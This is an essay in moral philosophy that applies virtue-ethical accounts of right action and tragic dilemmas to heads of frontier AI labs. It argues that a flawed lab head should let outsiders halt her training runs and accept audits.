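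Beatriz's acts can be right even in Hursthouse's demanding sense. Suppose she finds that her predecessor hid alarming test results, and she publishes them knowing the board may dismiss her. Kawall describes a petty thief, Henri, whose gang orders him to guard a kidnapped family that it plans to kill. He risks his life to help them escape. Kawall thinks this act is excellent despite Henri's past, partly because the gang's leaders, not Henri, created the danger. Beatriz risks less than Henri, but she also has less wrongdoing to make up for, if she was right to take the job.

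### Founding a lab and accepting the job

The criterion is easier to apply to the moment when each of them decided to begin. A virtuous person could consider starting a company, or a board could offer her a post, so she could find herself in either situation.

Founding a lab is harder to defend. In the Russian roulette case, a woman could justly take one man's turn with a safer revolver, but not add a turn of her own. A new lab is an extra turn when it opens. To justify founding it, its founder has to expect that it will later displace a worse lab, or improve other labs enough to make up for the hurry it causes.

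Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without her lab, 11% if she founds it and rivals don't adopt her safety methods, and 8% if they do. If *p* is the chance that they adopt them, the expected risk in per cent from founding the lab is 8*p* + 11(1 − *p*), or 11 − 3*p*, which is below 10 only if *p* is more than one third. She has to estimate *p* before the lab exists, and much of the estimate concerns her own influence and self-control. Coxon's phrase "hubristic gamble" fits this decision better than it fits Beatriz's. A founder could be right to take the gamble, but Clara wanted to be first, and a virtuous person would not act on that reason.

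Someone who accepts a post at an existing lab does not increase the number of labs. If Beatriz had declined, the board would have hired somebody else, so the replacement argument is almost literally true of her. She had to compare herself with the next candidate and ask whether accepting would make a reckless company look respectable.

But an honest candidate would say at the interview what would make her stop training new models, and a board that mainly wants to win would then choose someone else. If the board appoints her anyway, it may accept her conditions or assume that she will forget them once she has the job, so she would be wise to get them in writing. Investors screen founders in the same way. A virtuous person could come to run a frontier lab, but she would lose some chances that a less candid rival would take.

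Present leaders who use the thought experiment to judge themselves will be too lenient, because it ignores the fact that they chose to build this technology and didn't merely find themselves in charge of it. It also leaves out how they came to lead their labs, which is some of the best evidence about them. If a founder misled people to raise her first billion dollars, we have reason to doubt her when she says that the world is safer with her lab at the frontier.

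The people at risk, however, have more reason to care whether the next training run goes ahead than whether the person who orders it deserves praise. Imagining a virtuous newcomer in charge can help a board or a regulator work out what the company should do. If such a newcomer would keep Clara's lab at the frontier, that is a reason to keep the lab there, but not yet a reason to keep Clara in charge of it. She may owe it to everyone else to hand her job to someone they have more reason to trust.

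## Is the choice a tragic dilemma?

Beatriz inherited her lab and did nothing to start the race, so she can make a plea that Clara can't. She can say that every option open to her is terrible, that she will have to live with her choice for the rest of her life, and that nobody should blame her for it. Hursthouse takes such pleas seriously enough to include an exception in her definition of right action.

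### What makes a dilemma tragic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a moral dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both. Some conflicts of duty are too easily resolved to count as dilemmas. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates discusses whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. People should return what they borrow, but keeping others safe plainly matters more. Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case, in which a student was torn between fighting the Germans who had killed his brother and staying with his mother, who had no other comfort.

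A dilemma is resolvable if there is good reason to prefer one option, and irresolvable if there is none. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp orders a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says both will die if she refuses. She has a strong reason to choose, but perhaps no reason to choose one child over the other.

A dilemma can be tragic even when it is clear what to do, because the choice can still mar a virtuous person's life. Hursthouse (1995), in *Fallacies and moral dilemmas*, complained that utilitarians and deontologists argue about how to resolve dilemmas but overlook the possibility of resolving one "with remainder". The remainder is whatever a person still owes or rightly feels after making the best available choice, such as regret, an apology or repair.

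A lab head who cannot tell whether withdrawing would raise or lower the risk lacks information, which is a different problem from facing a tragic dilemma. If withdrawing would lower the risk, she has no dilemma, because withdrawing would both stop her from endangering people and make them safer. So she can claim to face a tragic dilemma only if the replacement argument is true. The claim is most plausible where withdrawing would double the risk, from 10% to 20%. Mara and Ines would both stay in that case, so the choice is resolvable, but they would still be helping to build something with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

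### The politician who ordered torture

The political theorist Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate, and his officials there ask him to authorise torturing a captured rebel leader who probably knows the location of bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours. He gives the order, although he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so in his campaign.

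Walzer thinks that the politician should give this order and that he commits a moral crime by giving it. Walzer calls this having "dirty hands". The politician knows he has done wrong, so it is not enough for him to feel sad like St Augustine's soldier, who is melancholy about killing in a just war but does not think he has done wrong. Walzer says the politician's willingness to bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is a good man.

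It sounds like a contradiction to say that someone did wrong by doing what he ought to do. The philosopher Kai Nielsen, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, thinks it is one. He holds that the politician should choose the lesser evil, and may then feel guilty without being guilty.

Hursthouse's clause about tragic dilemmas avoids the contradiction by separating the decision from the act, as she did for the man who promised to marry two women. Ordering the torture is the right decision if a virtuous person would make it, but a right act leaves a person with what Hume called "inward peace of mind". Torture is too terrible to leave anyone with that peace, so Hursthouse refuses to give the act "a tick of approval", though she does not call it wrong either. A virtuous politician would give the order with "immense regret and pain", not indifferently or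 gladly as a callous one would. She is blameless because the choice was forced, but her life is still marred.

Walzer thought politicians were especially likely to get dirty hands, partly because they claim to act for everyone while also serving themselves, and because they take risks that endanger others. He contrasted them with ordinary entrepreneurs, who only cater to our interests. A lab head who says she is running these risks for humanity makes the same claim as a politician, without having been elected.

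### Acting well and feeling terrible

Van Zyl agrees that Hursthouse avoids the contradiction, but objects that the clause allows moral luck, which occurs when how we judge what someone did depends on things outside her control. Walzer's politician did not start the war or plant the bombs. Even if he decides as wisely as anyone could, Hursthouse won't say that he acted well, and her only reason is that he faced this choice. An equally good politician who never faced it would have acted well throughout his career.

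Van Zyl asks in what sense the act is terrible, given that Hursthouse does not think it wrong. She considers several answers:

- **It is the sort of thing that vicious people do.** But the criterion asks what a virtuous person would do in these circumstances, and in these circumstances she would do it.
- **It breaks an absolute prohibition.** Then it would be wrong, which Hursthouse denies.
- **It ruins the life of the person who does it.** But Hursthouse says elsewhere that the virtues are only the best bet for a good life, and that someone may die or have her life ruined *because* she is virtuous. A right act can therefore be a disaster for the person who does it.

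Van Zyl concludes that a virtuous person can act well in a tragic dilemma. She did not cause the situation, she decides correctly and for the right reason, and she acts with the right feelings. Afterwards she should feel sorrow, perhaps for the rest of her life, but if she feels guilty she should remind herself that she is not to blame.

Kawall reaches a similar view through a more ordinary case. A battlefield doctor has to amputate both of a young soldier's legs without anaesthetic. The screams haunt the doctor, who would never seek out such an occasion. Most people would say he acted rightly, even admirably.

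Hursthouse might reply that the doctor regrets the war, not his own act. Kawall answers that if regret about circumstances does not matter, the only question left is whether the doctor's own act haunts him. That seems self-absorbed, since it was the soldier who lost his legs. If regret about circumstances does matter, hardly any good act counts as right, because even someone who gives money to Amnesty International wishes there were no political prisoners to help.

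Kawall also asks how badly marred a life has to be, and whether an hour or two of sorrow every few days would be enough. This matters for a lab head because a test based on peace of mind seems to favour people who are less easily troubled. Hursthouse partly answers this by saying that a very terrible act *should* haunt the person who did it, whether or not it does. But then we need to know what makes the act terrible before we can say who should be haunted, and that was van Zyl's question.

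### Failures that nobody could have avoided

Tessman (2023) argues in *When the Heavens Fall* that the act is terrible because it is a moral failure, even though the person could not have avoided failing. Hursthouse rejects this view. Tessman distinguishes between negotiable and non-negotiable requirements. If you break a trivial promise to help someone in serious trouble, the good you do makes up for the broken promise, which no longer binds you, so the requirement to keep it was negotiable. The requirement to protect a child in your care is non-negotiable because nothing makes up for the child's death. It still binds you when you cannot meet it, so if two such requirements conflict, you fail whatever you do.

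To hold this view, Tessman rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can", which many philosophers take for granted. Suppose that a lab head ought to withdraw and also ought to stay. If a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, then the lab head ought to both withdraw and stay. But she can't do both, so if "ought" implies "can", it is false that she ought to. Anyone who believes in such dilemmas must therefore reject one of these two principles.

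Tessman also has an account of dirty hands, in which some people have to ask both what they ought to do and what ought to happen. One of her examples is a kindergarten teacher who has barred the classroom door against a gunman, with 24 children inside and one still in the bathroom. It would be best if the door stayed shut, but the teacher ought to protect the child outside. Tessman thinks there is no common scale for weighing these two answers, so the teacher can never know that the choice was correct.

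This fits the lab head's situation well. If the replacement argument is right, it would be best for a careful lab to stay at the frontier, but she ought not to endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Mara gives more weight to her own actions, and Ines gives more weight to outcomes.

People dislike seeing anyone consider certain trade-offs. Tessman describes an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants were outraged if he chose the other needs. They were also outraged if he saved the boy after much thought, but not if he saved him at once. A lab head who publishes the risk of extinction she would accept can expect a similar reaction, though never having thought about that risk would be worse.

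Strong feelings do not prove that Tessman is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can appropriately feel intense regret without having done wrong, as Kawall's doctor presumably does. Insisting that he should feel *guilt* assumes that he did wrong, which is the point in dispute. Tessman describes very well what such choices are like for the people who make them, but van Zyl can accept most of that description and still say that those people acted well.

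### Is the choice forced?

What follows applies these philosophers' conditions to AI labs, a case they did not consider. Hursthouse calls the agent in a tragic dilemma blameless because her choice is forced. Walzer's politician has 24 hours to act, whereas a lab head usually has months between models and could resign at any time.

Resigning would still leave her open to blame, though, if her successor would be less careful. Walzer thinks we probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, much as we have a legal right not to incriminate ourselves. This right is a good defense for turning the job down but a weaker one for resigning after accepting it. Walzer says a candidate who runs for office and then refuses to get his hands dirty should have stayed at home.

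Hursthouse also advises people to look for a third way. In a passage that van Zyl quotes, she writes that hard choices "do not come to us conveniently labelled as distressing or tragic dilemmas", and that a virtuous person is slow to conclude that she faces one. Van Zyl adds that such a person would nearly always find another way.

A lab head has several alternatives to racing. She could announce that she will stop training stronger models on the day her two closest rivals do, with inspectors in all three companies. If competition law forbids such a deal, she could ask the government to impose the same terms. She loses very little if the others refuse the offer, and it could end the race if they accept. She cannot say that her rivals left her no choice until she has made the offer and they have turned it down.

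### Terrible, or only risky?

The politician's prisoner will certainly suffer, whereas a training run will probably hurt nobody. Hursthouse's examples of terrible things are killing someone, letting someone die, betraying a trust and violating someone's serious rights. Most risks do not belong on that list, because otherwise it would be terrible to drive to work. But a builder who swings a heavy load over a full school playground, knowing there is a one in ten chance it will fall, does something terrible to those children even if it doesn't. A lab head who thinks her project has a one in ten chance of killing everyone cannot reasonably call it merely risky.

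Withdrawing is different because she would no longer endanger anyone, and any extra danger would come from her rivals. If the risk doubles, withdrawing begins to look like letting people die, and she resembles a politician who refuses to order the torture and waits for the bombs to go off. If the risk rises only from 10% to 12%, withdrawing has a grave consequence but is hardly a terrible deed. A virtuous person might still choose either option at 12%, but the one who stays bears much more responsibility.

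According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer later came to think that leaders may dirty their hands only in a "supreme emergency", when a whole community faces destruction. His main example was the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely. The threat of human extinction would also qualify. But bombing German cities did not itself make a Nazi victory more likely, whereas a lab head who builds powerful AI to reduce the danger from it may add to that danger. She therefore needs better evidence than Britain's leaders did that her terrible act will help.

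She might say instead that other people are responsible for the harm. Jennifer Rubenstein proposed the term "spattered hands" for aid agencies in refugee camps where armed groups exploit the food and medicine they provide. Agencies that leave abandon people in need, while those that stay unintentionally help prolong the fighting. But those agencies are handing out food, whereas the lab is making the dangerous technology itself.

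### Who made the situation?

Van Zyl defends the virtuous agent on the assumption that the agent does not enter the situation "with his hands already dirty". Clara helped to start the race, so her dilemma is partly of her own making. She therefore cannot use this defence, though Beatriz can, at least in her first year.

After that it becomes harder, because a lab that keeps pace adds to the pressure on the others. When three lab heads each say that the other two leave them no choice, all three may be telling the truth. But if Beatriz keeps pace for five years, she will have helped create much of the pressure she is under by then.

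### If nothing happens

If the lab head takes the risk, the most likely outcome by her own estimate is that nothing goes wrong. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which leaves a 90% chance that people carry on, perhaps with better medicine, and that business schools teach her decision as an example of boldness.

Hursthouse's definition of a tragic dilemma fits this case awkwardly. If the catastrophe happens, the lab head dies in it, so she does not emerge from her dilemma with a marred life. If it doesn't happen, she has killed nobody. So if her life could be marred only by causing deaths, her choice would not be tragic in any future she survived.

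It makes more sense to say that the gamble should trouble her however it turns out. In a passage Kawall quotes, Hursthouse says that the "mere fact" of having intentionally done something very terrible should haunt a person. The lab head intentionally exposed everyone to the danger, and that is true even if no harm results.

Walzer discusses a view he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a good result justifies a terrible act after the event. He expects the politician to feel relieved if the result is good, and thinks the politician's victims might forgive him. But Walzer sees no reason for a good man to think himself justified, because "history has no powers of absolution". Results have many causes, and a good one may be a fluke. Machiavelli wrote that the result excuses the act, and Walzer takes him to mean that people forget a ruler's crimes when they praise his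 success.

Survival is also weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose that, before a launch, an observer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If the launch goes well, the probability that the risk was 10% falls from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. The good outcome therefore gives the lab head almost no grounds for claiming to have been right about the risk.

Luck affects what people feel even when they are careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who is driving safely when a seven-year-old on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill is not at fault, but we would find it chilling if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about. A driver who took the same street just as carefully a minute earlier feels no guilt and has no need to. A lab head whose gamble succeeds might compare herself to this earlier driver, but she took a far larger risk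 than ordinary driving involves.

### What she would still owe

Van Zyl thinks a tragic dilemma leaves a person with further moral questions, such as whether she owes anyone an apology and whether carrying on much as before would be disrespectful. A lab head who stays at the frontier would owe at least candour, repair of any harm, and support for limits that would end the dilemma.

Candour means admitting the wrong as well as giving the reason for it. Walzer quotes Hamlet, who tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind", and points out that Hamlet does not deny being cruel. A lab head could say, "We are exposing you to a danger you never accepted, because we think you would be in more danger without us." If she says only that her company builds AI responsibly, she has not admitted the wrong. She should also make the admission at product launches, since few of her customers read long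 essays about risk.

Extinction would leave nobody to make amends to, so the lab head has to make amends in advance. She could pay for outside testing, give her safety research to her rivals, and share the profits with people who bear the risk but own no stock. Walzer distrusts leaders who atone only by suffering, because such a leader "himself fixes the price he pays". He would prefer someone else to set the penance, though he admits no suitable authority exists. The lab head could create a modest one by letting an independent panel decide how much of her fortune she gives up.

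Enforced limits on every lab matter most, because they would let a lab head stop endangering people without leaving them to someone worse. The philosopher Ruth Marcus argued that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. The encyclopedia observes that this doesn't help a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and also be candid with the court. She can imagine a world in which clients never commit perjury, but she cannot bring it about. A lab head can do more, since her money, expertise and access to ministers would help to bring about limits on every lab.

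Walzer's politician orders torture once. If he were still ordering it every three months, we would ask what had happened to the peace talks rather than how he lived with what he had done.

### Agamemnon's change of heart

In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the king is leading a Greek fleet to Troy on the orders of Zeus when the winds turn against him. The goddess Artemis demands that he sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the fleet can sail. In Bill Moyers's interview *Martha Nussbaum*, the philosopher describes him as caught between "two deep and entirely legitimate commitments".

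Jackson and Vermaak's *Blaming Agamemnon* sets out Nussbaum's reading in detail. Nussbaum thinks that Agamemnon decides correctly, because everyone, including his daughter Iphigenia, will die if he refuses to sacrifice her. The chorus blames him for how his feelings then change, because he behaves as if having a good reason to kill her made it good to want to. While he is deciding, he sees that both options are evil. Once he has decided, he declares it right and holy to desire the sacrifice with "exceedingly impassioned passion", and hopes that all will turn out well.

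A lab head can do the same. She agonises for weeks over whether to train the next model, concludes with regret that she must, and a few months later calls it the most exciting thing her company has ever made. She finds the decision about the following model easier because she has already agonised once. *Moral Dilemmas in Greek Tragedies* describes a related temptation to think that Agamemnon was simply unlucky and should "grit his teeth, make the decision and then get on with his life". In both cases, talk of tragedy becomes an excuse to treat the matter as closed.

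Jackson and Vermaak doubt that Aeschylus meant what Nussbaum finds in the play. They do not expect the chorus's judgments to be consistent, because it speaks for many different people, and they hear anxiety in Agamemnon's hope that all will be well. They suggest that he may have to turn himself into a monster because he is too sensitive to go through with the killing otherwise. That is plausible, and it is the kindest explanation of a lab head who smiles at a product launch while privately dreading the product. But Agamemnon had to harden himself for a single act, whereas a lab head who will face the same decision again next year needs to keep her horror, because it may make her stop.

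### When the plea would be true

Suppose Beatriz has asked her rivals for a joint pause and her government for an order to stop, and both have refused. Independent assessors, whom she does not pay, estimate that closing her lab would raise the risk from 10% to 20%, because her researchers and computers would go to a company with no safety staff. She has given an outside body the power to halt her training runs and has handed over her shares, and she tells anyone who asks that nobody should be in a position to do what she is doing. Her appeal to tragedy would then be sincere and, as far as anyone could tell, correct.

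Carlsmith's essay and Anthropic's constitution for Claude come close to this. Both concede that people ought to develop AI more cautiously than they do and give a reason for taking part anyway. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it does not support the 20% figure, and the reason for taking part fails without a similar figure.

Hursthouse would say that Beatriz made the right decision but did not perform a right act. Tessman would say that she failed in a way she could not have avoided. Van Zyl would say that she acted well and ought to feel terrible. Van Zyl's verdict seems the fairest, since it is odd to fault Beatriz for other people's recklessness, but that verdict holds only while she has no better option. If a rival offers to pause next spring and she trains another model anyway, she can no longer call her choice tragic.

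## What should a lab head who lacks the virtues do?

Beatriz's plea was believable partly because she had handed over her shares and let outsiders halt her training runs. A lab head with a worse character needs such precautions more than Beatriz does. But a fully virtuous person has no weaknesses to guard against, so it is hard to see how the virtuous-agent criterion could recommend these precautions.

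Suppose Nora runs a frontier lab. She treats her staff well, she doesn't lie, and she sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe. But nearly all her money is in the company's shares, and she can't stand the head of the lab closest behind hers. Her safety team has asked for a pause three times in two years. She agreed once, in a quiet month. The other two requests came just before a rival released a new model, and both times she honestly believed the team was overreacting.

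A fully virtuous head might safely keep the power to decide when to pause, since neither money nor rivalry would distort her judgement. But even she has a reason of justice to share that power, because other people's safety should not depend on one person staying good. Nora has a further reason to share it, because her judgement fails just when people most need it. It seems obvious that she should give others the power to stop her, let in outside auditors and limit her financial stake.

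### The liar's log and the sore loser

Johnson (2003), in *Virtue and right*, raised the best-known version of this problem. Stichter (2010), in *Virtues, Skills, and Right Action*, retells Johnson's example of a habitual liar who wants to reform and starts writing down the lies he tells. Writing them down is surely the right thing for him to do, but a completely honest person would have no lies to write down. The liar can't just start behaving like her either, because psychological research that Stichter cites suggests that people need this sort of deliberate attention to overcome old habits.

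Kawall pairs the liar with a bad-tempered tennis player who has just lost a match. A virtuous player would walk over and congratulate the winner, but this player would almost certainly start a fight if he tried that, so he should smile politely and leave.

The criterion combines two claims, and each man is a counterexample to one of them:

- An act is right *only if* a virtuous person would do it. The liar's log is right, but no virtuous person would keep one.
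- An act is right *if* a virtuous person would do it. A virtuous person would congratulate the winner, but it would be wrong for the sore loser to try.

Nora's case threatens both claims. She should sell shares to think more clearly, which a virtuous lab head would not need to do. She should also not keep sole control over pauses, even if a virtuous lab head could. The difficulty comes from her character, and she need not have wronged anybody yet, unlike the man who promised to marry two women.

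Nieswandt and Hlobil mention a much older example, from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, a precaution he would not need if he could resist the song.

### Acting on a virtuous person's reasons

Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes looking at a virtuous person's reasons instead of her acts. On this definition, an act is right if and only if it accords with the reasons that would guide a completely virtuous person in the circumstances. The liar who keeps his log for the sake of honesty therefore acts rightly, and so does the sore loser who leaves to be courteous, the same reason a better loser shakes hands.

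The proposal works quite well for Nora. Suppose a manager at her lab wants to choose his brother's company as a supplier. A virtuous head would take the decision away from him, because people should not judge matters in which they have a large stake. Nora can act on the same reason by taking the decision about pauses away from herself.

Kawall reports that the philosopher Frans Svensson doubts this is still virtue ethics, because if the reasons make the act right, the virtuous person is merely someone who responds to them reliably. Svensson also doubts that the liar and the honest person share a reason, since the liar is trying to acquire honesty and the honest person only has to maintain it. Kawall replies that both can act on reasons of honesty, though in different ways.

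McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, thinks this stretches the idea of a shared reason too far. His example comes from the television series *Dexter*. Dexter and his stepsister Deb both want justice and a safer city, but Deb is a police detective and Dexter murders criminals who have escaped punishment. Reasons described this generally will justify terrible acts, but if we describe them more precisely, virtuous and flawed people will no longer share them.

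Van Zyl raises an objection that is more serious for a lab head. She supposes that the man with two fiancées is also hopelessly addicted to drugs. A virtuous man would have reasons to marry one of the women, such as keeping promises and taking responsibility, but the addict should marry nobody until he has overcome his addiction. Similarly, "somebody careful has to stay in control" might be a good reason for a virtuous head to keep her discretion. Nora finds that reason just as convincing, but it doesn't apply to her because she isn't careful in the weeks that matter. She is also least likely to notice this in those weeks.

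### "Ought" without "right"

Daniel Russell (2008) answers Johnson differently in *That "Ought" Does Not Imply "Right"*. He argues that virtue ethicists do not assume that whatever a person ought to do is right. By "right", Hursthouse usually means admirable. The liar ought to keep his log, but keeping it is not admirable, so it is not a counterexample to her criterion.

This fits how we praise people fairly well. A man who gives a friend his car keys before drinking does what he ought to, but we wouldn't call him heroic. Nora would deserve about as much credit for giving up control. Nieswandt and Hlobil think the proposal gives too little credit, since the liar's efforts seem somewhat praiseworthy.

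A bigger problem, as Van Zyl points out, is that Russell explains why the log is not "right" but not why the liar ought to keep it. Nora has a document on her desk that would let three outsiders stop her training runs, and she wants to know whether to sign it, not whether she would deserve praise for signing.

Van Zyl's own advice, to avoid what a vicious person would do, is more practical. She describes a man with malicious and cowardly desires who is invited to a party. A virtuous person might go because it would be lovely to see everyone. He should consider instead that he will probably drink too much, or lose his temper when he sees a former girlfriend with her new lover.

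Nora could likewise ask what a greedy and envious head would do in the week before a rival's launch, and then arrange things so that she can't do it. Van Zyl cites Aristotle, who advised people to pull hard against their own failings to reach the mean between two vices. Nora's failing is that she pauses too little, so she should pause somewhat more readily than she thinks necessary.

### McAleer's four proposals

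McAleer considers turning this advice into a definition, on which an act is wrong if and only if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. The definition makes it wrong not to try to improve, since vicious people don't try. But as Nieswandt and Hlobil point out, someone with a vice can act in character and still do the right thing. A greedy head might invite auditors in because investors like them, but that doesn't mean Nora should keep them out.

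McAleer also considers keeping Hursthouse's criterion and adding a category of "countererogatory" acts, which are wrong but good to do. His example is a man who cuts down from two packs of cigarettes a day to half a pack. He shouldn't smoke at all, but his progress is praiseworthy. The category fits half-measures well. If Nora gave up control over pauses for her largest models only, that would be good, though still less than she ought to do. The category doesn't fit giving up control completely, or the liar's log, because neither is a smaller amount of something wrong.

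A third definition comes from the Confucian philosopher Mengzi (Mencius). In McAleer's version, an act is right if and only if it expresses benevolence, righteousness, ritual propriety or wisdom. Righteousness here includes a sense of what is appropriate, and what is appropriate depends partly on the character of the person acting. When two students asked Confucius whether they should act at once on what they learned, he told the hesitant one to go ahead and the impetuous one to wait. A sensible board would likewise tell a timid head to go ahead and Nora to wait.

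McAleer does not let people use their weaknesses as an excuse. He agrees with Mengzi that someone who steals a neighbour's chicken every day should stop, not cut down to one a month. But he admits that his definition still leaves a great deal to judgement. His wording also seems to count an act as right if it expresses any one of the four virtues, so a benevolent but unjust act would qualify. Nora could then defend her haste by pointing to the patients she hopes to cure.

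On McAleer's last proposal, an act is right if and only if it respects, promotes or expresses the virtue most relevant to the circumstances. Keeping the log is right because it promotes honesty in the liar. McAleer notices that murdering a dozen vicious people might also promote virtue by improving its overall balance over vice. To avoid counting such murders as right, he suggests considering only the agent's own virtue, or adding a ban on acting viciously.

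But a precaution may be right even if it does nothing for the agent's character. The rope kept Ulysses alive without making him better at resisting temptation. Nora might become more careless once she knows that others will catch her mistakes. She should still let them stop her, because this protects other people. McAleer can allow for this by saying that Nora respects justice, but then her own improvement is irrelevant. This difference is hard to see in Johnson's example, because the liar's log is useful only if it changes him.

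### Virtue as a skill

Stichter compares acquiring a virtue with learning to drive or play chess. He relies on research by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who divide learning a skill into five stages, from novice to expert. A novice driver follows simple rules, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour, while an expert changes gear without noticing. The novice can't do what the expert does, except by luck, so it makes no sense to tell him to drive as an expert would.

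Nora is experienced at running a company but a novice at resisting rivalry, so she needs a rule that does not depend on her judgement at the time. For example, the lab might stop training for 30 days whenever two of her three safety managers ask it to. A wise head would find this rule crude, and it would sometimes stop a harmless run, but Nora still needs it, just as beginner drivers need simple rules that fail in the rain or heavy traffic.

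Stichter thinks the comparison also explains why people have a duty to improve. Nobody masters a difficult skill without wanting to get better at it for years, and even experts decline if they stop practising. A virtuous person therefore keeps the desire to improve that made her virtuous. Stichter calls this only a partial solution. He agrees with Johnson that Hursthouse's definition of right action fails, but he has no complete replacement.

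He also thinks competence is a more realistic expectation for most adults than expertise. Stuart Dreyfus captained his college chess team but never got past the competent stage. He disliked fast games because he had no time to work out his moves, while some teammates who played many of them became masters. Nora can get some practice controlling her rivalry when the stakes are low, for instance when a competitor hires one of her researchers, but she should not expect to have mastered it by the next launch.

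### Advice from someone who knows everything

An act could instead count as right if a virtuous person would *advise* it, which might seem simpler. An honest person could advise the liar to keep a log without needing one herself. But Johnson doubts that virtuous people are always good at giving advice, as Stichter explains. A native speaker knows which sentences sound right, but may be unable to state the grammar or teach it. Similarly, someone who has never envied anybody may have little idea how Nora should manage her envy, and a recovering gambler who gives his wife his bank card every Friday might be more helpful.

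Kawall proposes virtuous observers, who only have to approve or disapprove of an act. An act is permissible if and only if at least one unimpaired, fully informed, virtuous observer would judge it permissible. It is required if and only if all such observers would judge it required, and it is praiseworthy to the extent that they would judge it praiseworthy. These observers can approve of the liar's log and the tennis player's quiet exit, although they would never be in either situation themselves.

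Svensson objects that this lumps together all the acts the observers approve of, from the merely acceptable to the heroic. Kawall replies that approval varies in strength and content. For example, you can approve of a piece of music for a party but not for a memorial service.

Kawall makes his observers fully informed because even virtuous people make mistakes. Someone with excellent but misleading evidence might attack an innocent traveller she mistakes for a wanted murderer. An observer who knew the truth would not approve of the attack.

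For Nora, however, full information creates a problem. Fully informed observers would know whether her next training run will end in disaster. If it won't, they may see no need for anyone else to be able to stop it. Installing a safeguard would then be right only when it is going to be needed, which is like saying that people should wear seat belts only on days when they crash. It would make more sense to imagine observers who know Nora very well but know no more about the future than she does. A few honest former colleagues might come close to being such observers.

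### Doing without perfect people

In the conference paper *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics*, Curzer (2015) argues that virtue ethicists should stop using ideals altogether. We can tell that one chair is better than another without having a perfect chair in mind. Ideals can also be harmful. Some people give up when they realise they can't meet them, and abusive spouses use them to convince their victims that they are failures. Curzer thinks people have a virtue if they see, feel, choose and act well enough, reliably enough.

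Two of Curzer's examples closely resemble Nora's case. Quigley knows that people tend to favour themselves when they share things out, so whenever he has a conflict of interest he takes slightly less than his share. Rosy, who has recently stopped drinking, misses her best friend's wedding because there will be an open bar. Curzer says that Rosy does the right thing but not the temperate thing, which would be to attend and drink moderately. Quigley's precaution is virtuous, though the resulting division is wrong.

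Curzer therefore denies that right acts and virtuous acts are always the same. He thinks we should work out which acts are virtuous by adjusting our theories and our judgements about cases until they agree. What virtuous people do is important evidence, but it does not settle the matter by itself.

His standard of "well enough" suits most of us, but it may be too lenient for a lab head. To illustrate a different point, Curzer supposes that having a virtue means handling 99.5% of the relevant situations well. If Nora made 200 decisions a year that affected safety, she could get one wrong every year and still meet this standard. Curzer also describes Obadiah, who is fair about everything important but inflates his travel expenses. Nora, by contrast, is fair about small things but unreliable about the biggest ones. Curzer could set a stricter threshold for graver decisions, and he would need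 to do so for a frontier lab.

Russell (2023) agrees with Curzer that people should aim at improvements they can reach, but he thinks we need ideals to tell which changes would be improvements. Curzer seems to be right about Nora's immediate decision, since anyone can see that she would run the lab better with an auditor. An ideal may help more with harder questions, such as whether she should try to become less competitive or just learn to compete over something harmless.

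Nieswandt and Hlobil keep the ideal of the virtuous person, but theirs is prepared for failings she does not have, much as an ideal car still has a spare tyre. They define a right act as one that could result from good practical reasoning by the person concerned. They count reasoning as good if people in a flourishing society would have to be disposed to reason that way.

This is the most convincing of the repairs for a lab head, because it makes her precautions part of virtue. A virtuous person who took over a lab would know that ten years of wealth and flattery might change her. On her first day, she would give others the power to stop her, while she was still confident they would never need it.

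This advice may not help some people. Nieswandt and Hlobil accept that a person's attitudes can be so distorted that no good reasoning is available to her, and hence no right act. If Nora came to believe that every critic was secretly working for her rival, she would not bind herself, and others would have to restrain her.

The accounts can be compared by what they imply about the document on Nora's desk:

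| Account | Should Nora let others stop her? |
|---|---|
| Hursthouse's criterion, unrevised | Only if a virtuous head would too; Nora's own weakness gives no reason |
| A virtuous person's reasons | Yes, because people should not judge matters in which they have a large stake |
| "Ought" without "right" | She ought to, but it would not be an excellent act |
| Avoiding vice | Yes, if a greedy and envious head would refuse |
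| "Countererogatory" acts | It would be good, even if technically "wrong" |
| Mengzi's virtues | Yes, because it is appropriate for someone with her character |
| Promoting virtue | Yes, if it respects justice or improves her |
| Virtue as a skill | Yes, because a novice should not rely on an expert's discretion |
| Informed observers | Probably, but it may depend on facts that nobody has |
| Virtue without ideals | Yes, as Rosy should avoid the open bar |
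| Readiness for failure | Yes, and a virtuous head would have done it already |

Nearly all of the revised accounts support signing. Their defenders disagree about why she should sign and whether to call signing "right", but she can sign without settling either question.

### Does character make much difference?

Some philosophers doubt anybody has the kind of character that virtue ethicists describe. They are called situationists because they think circumstances shape conduct more than character does. John Doris made the case in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), drawing on experiments in social psychology.

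John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students across a campus to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Being in a slight hurry apparently influenced their behavior more than whatever had led them to study theology.

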